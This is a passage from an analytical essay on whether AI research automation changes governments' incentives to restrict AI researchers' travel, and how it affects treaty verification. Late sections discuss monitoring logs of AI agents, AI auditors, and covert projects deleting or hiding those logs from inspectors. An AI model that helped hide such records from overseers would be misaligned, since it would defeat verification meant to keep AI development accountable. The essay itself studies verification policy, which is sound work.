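The test was limited to two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had their own views on how to answer the questions. Other experts can use the released agent logs and reviews to judge at least one of the papers for themselves. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

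The agents also worked without any human direction, so the test doesn't show how much they needed. If ten minutes of advice a day would have fixed both papers, one researcher could direct dozens of agents, and a country could do without some of its staff, but not if the agents needed close supervision throughout.

AI does better on tasks whose results a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents beat human experts at training small language models quickly and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. A state could therefore do without the people who tune such systems sooner than those who choose what to study. Experts disagree about how far automation will go, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The evidence so far suggests that losing senior researchers still sets a laboratory back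 much more than the share of its work that is automated would imply.

### Why cheaper restrictions may not mean more of them

A government will weigh the drawbacks of restrictions against what they protect, and automation may reduce both. Today much of the know-how behind a leading model is in the heads of the people who trained it. If AI systems do the research, more of that know-how will be in the model's weights and in the records of its work. Keeping an engineer at home would then protect less, because a rival who copied the weights would hardly need her. Guards and computer security would protect the weights and records better than requiring researchers to get approval before going abroad.

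This applies to trade secrets but not to treaty violations. An engineer can report an undeclared building even if she doesn't know how the AI system inside it improved its own training method. A state with a covert project would therefore have as much reason as before to keep her away from inspectors.

Governments may also restrict models instead of people. The American order of June 2026 restricted models, and Anthropic's customers everywhere lost access to two of them. A travel rule for researchers would have covered a few thousand people at most. Controls on models could therefore cause far more friction with other countries, even if they hold back less research.

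OpenAI's safety measures suggest that such a control might reduce research computing only a little. In August 2026 the company tightened security around its Astra model after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing assigned to a group of training workloads for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers used about 85 per cent of the freed capacity on other models. Computing time is a poor measure of progress, since work on a weaker model may be worth less. A government order might also cover all of a company's best models, leaving researchers nothing comparable to switch to.

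Scher expects that AI will do a substantial share of research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. His catalogue includes measures to prevent states and companies from developing or spreading AI systems that can do AI research. These measures would be hard to enforce, because AI systems are easy to copy and small ones run on consumer hardware. But monitoring software intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people intensively.

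A treaty could itself reduce what a state loses by restricting its researchers. Scher guesses that a ban on frontier research would reduce worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A state that obeyed the ban would lose little by keeping its frontier researchers at home, since most of their old work would be illegal. Its remaining reason to confine them would be to protect what they already knew, so the verifier could ask it to let them travel once that knowledge was out of date.

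### Scarce researchers in China

Beijing seems to have accepted the drawbacks of its controls on AI researchers because it thought losing these people would be worse. Bloomberg's report, which relies on unnamed sources, describes elite AI engineers as strategic assets. A government that thought AI could soon replace its researchers would have little reason to treat them this way.

The timing and scope of the restrictions also suggest that automation did not cause them. Chinese nuclear scientists needed permission to travel long before AI could do any research. The September 2026 extension of exit approval to families reportedly covered chip executives as well as AI executives, and automated AI research would not obviously make a chip executive easier to replace.

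Officials might introduce controls because researchers are scarce, then keep them because automation has made the controls less disruptive to research. Agencies seldom give up a list of names they already use, and by then the companies might have stopped complaining.

### Who is left to talk to a verifier

Even if automation gave governments no new reason to restrict researchers, it would reduce the number of people who could report a violation. That would make disclosure less likely, as cutting off researchers' contact does. Baker and colleagues say that people-based verification would become less effective if AI development needed fewer staff.

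Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI could do all the engineering, an organisation would still have leaders, staff who build and maintain its data centres, and people who oversee AI systems in use. These groups would be useful to a verifier in different ways. A chief executive knows what the project is for but has the most to lose by revealing it. A technician who replaces faulty chips may know only that a building exists and is unusually well guarded, but that could be enough to justify an inspection. If China continued to choose whom to restrict by their importance, the technician might still be free to travel.

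The companies might also train their AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Baker and colleagues note this possibility in a footnote, but add that people could remove the behaviour or never build it in. Those people would then know about the violation and could report it themselves. AI could also help with technical checks, because an AI auditor could examine a developer's secret code and the two sides could then erase its memory, which they can't do with a human inspector.

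Automated research may also leave more evidence. Two engineers can discuss a forbidden experiment over lunch without creating a record, but companies that monitor their AI agents, as Anthropic does, keep extensive logs of what the agents do. Inspectors could ask to search those logs at a declared developer, but a covert project could delete its logs or conceal that they existed.

### What would tell the explanations apart

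Researchers could measure how much direction AI needs by repeating the test by Kirgis and colleagues with different amounts of human help. One agent might get no advice, another an hour a week and a third an hour a day. If an hour a week were enough to produce publishable work, a state could lose many of its researchers and give up little. A simpler check would be to examine OpenAI's record of interventions. If its agents took on longer tasks and needed help less often, that would strengthen the case that a state gives up little by restricting its researchers.

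High pay is another sign that leading AI scientists are hard to replace. Fry and Glennon compare their earnings with those of elite athletes, and companies would hardly offer so much otherwise. If pay fell while travel controls spread, a plausible reason for the controls would be that governments lose less by imposing them. Governments would more likely be guarding people they still needed if pay stayed high.

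The names on China's list would be the best evidence of Beijing's motives. If officials believed they lost little by confining researchers, they could add many ordinary engineers, starting at the laboratories that had automated most. If they were protecting scarce knowledge, they would keep the list short and remove people whose skills AI had matched. They might also tighten controls as much on chip specialists, whose work AI research agents don't do, as on AI researchers. Outsiders can't check which is happening while the list stays secret.
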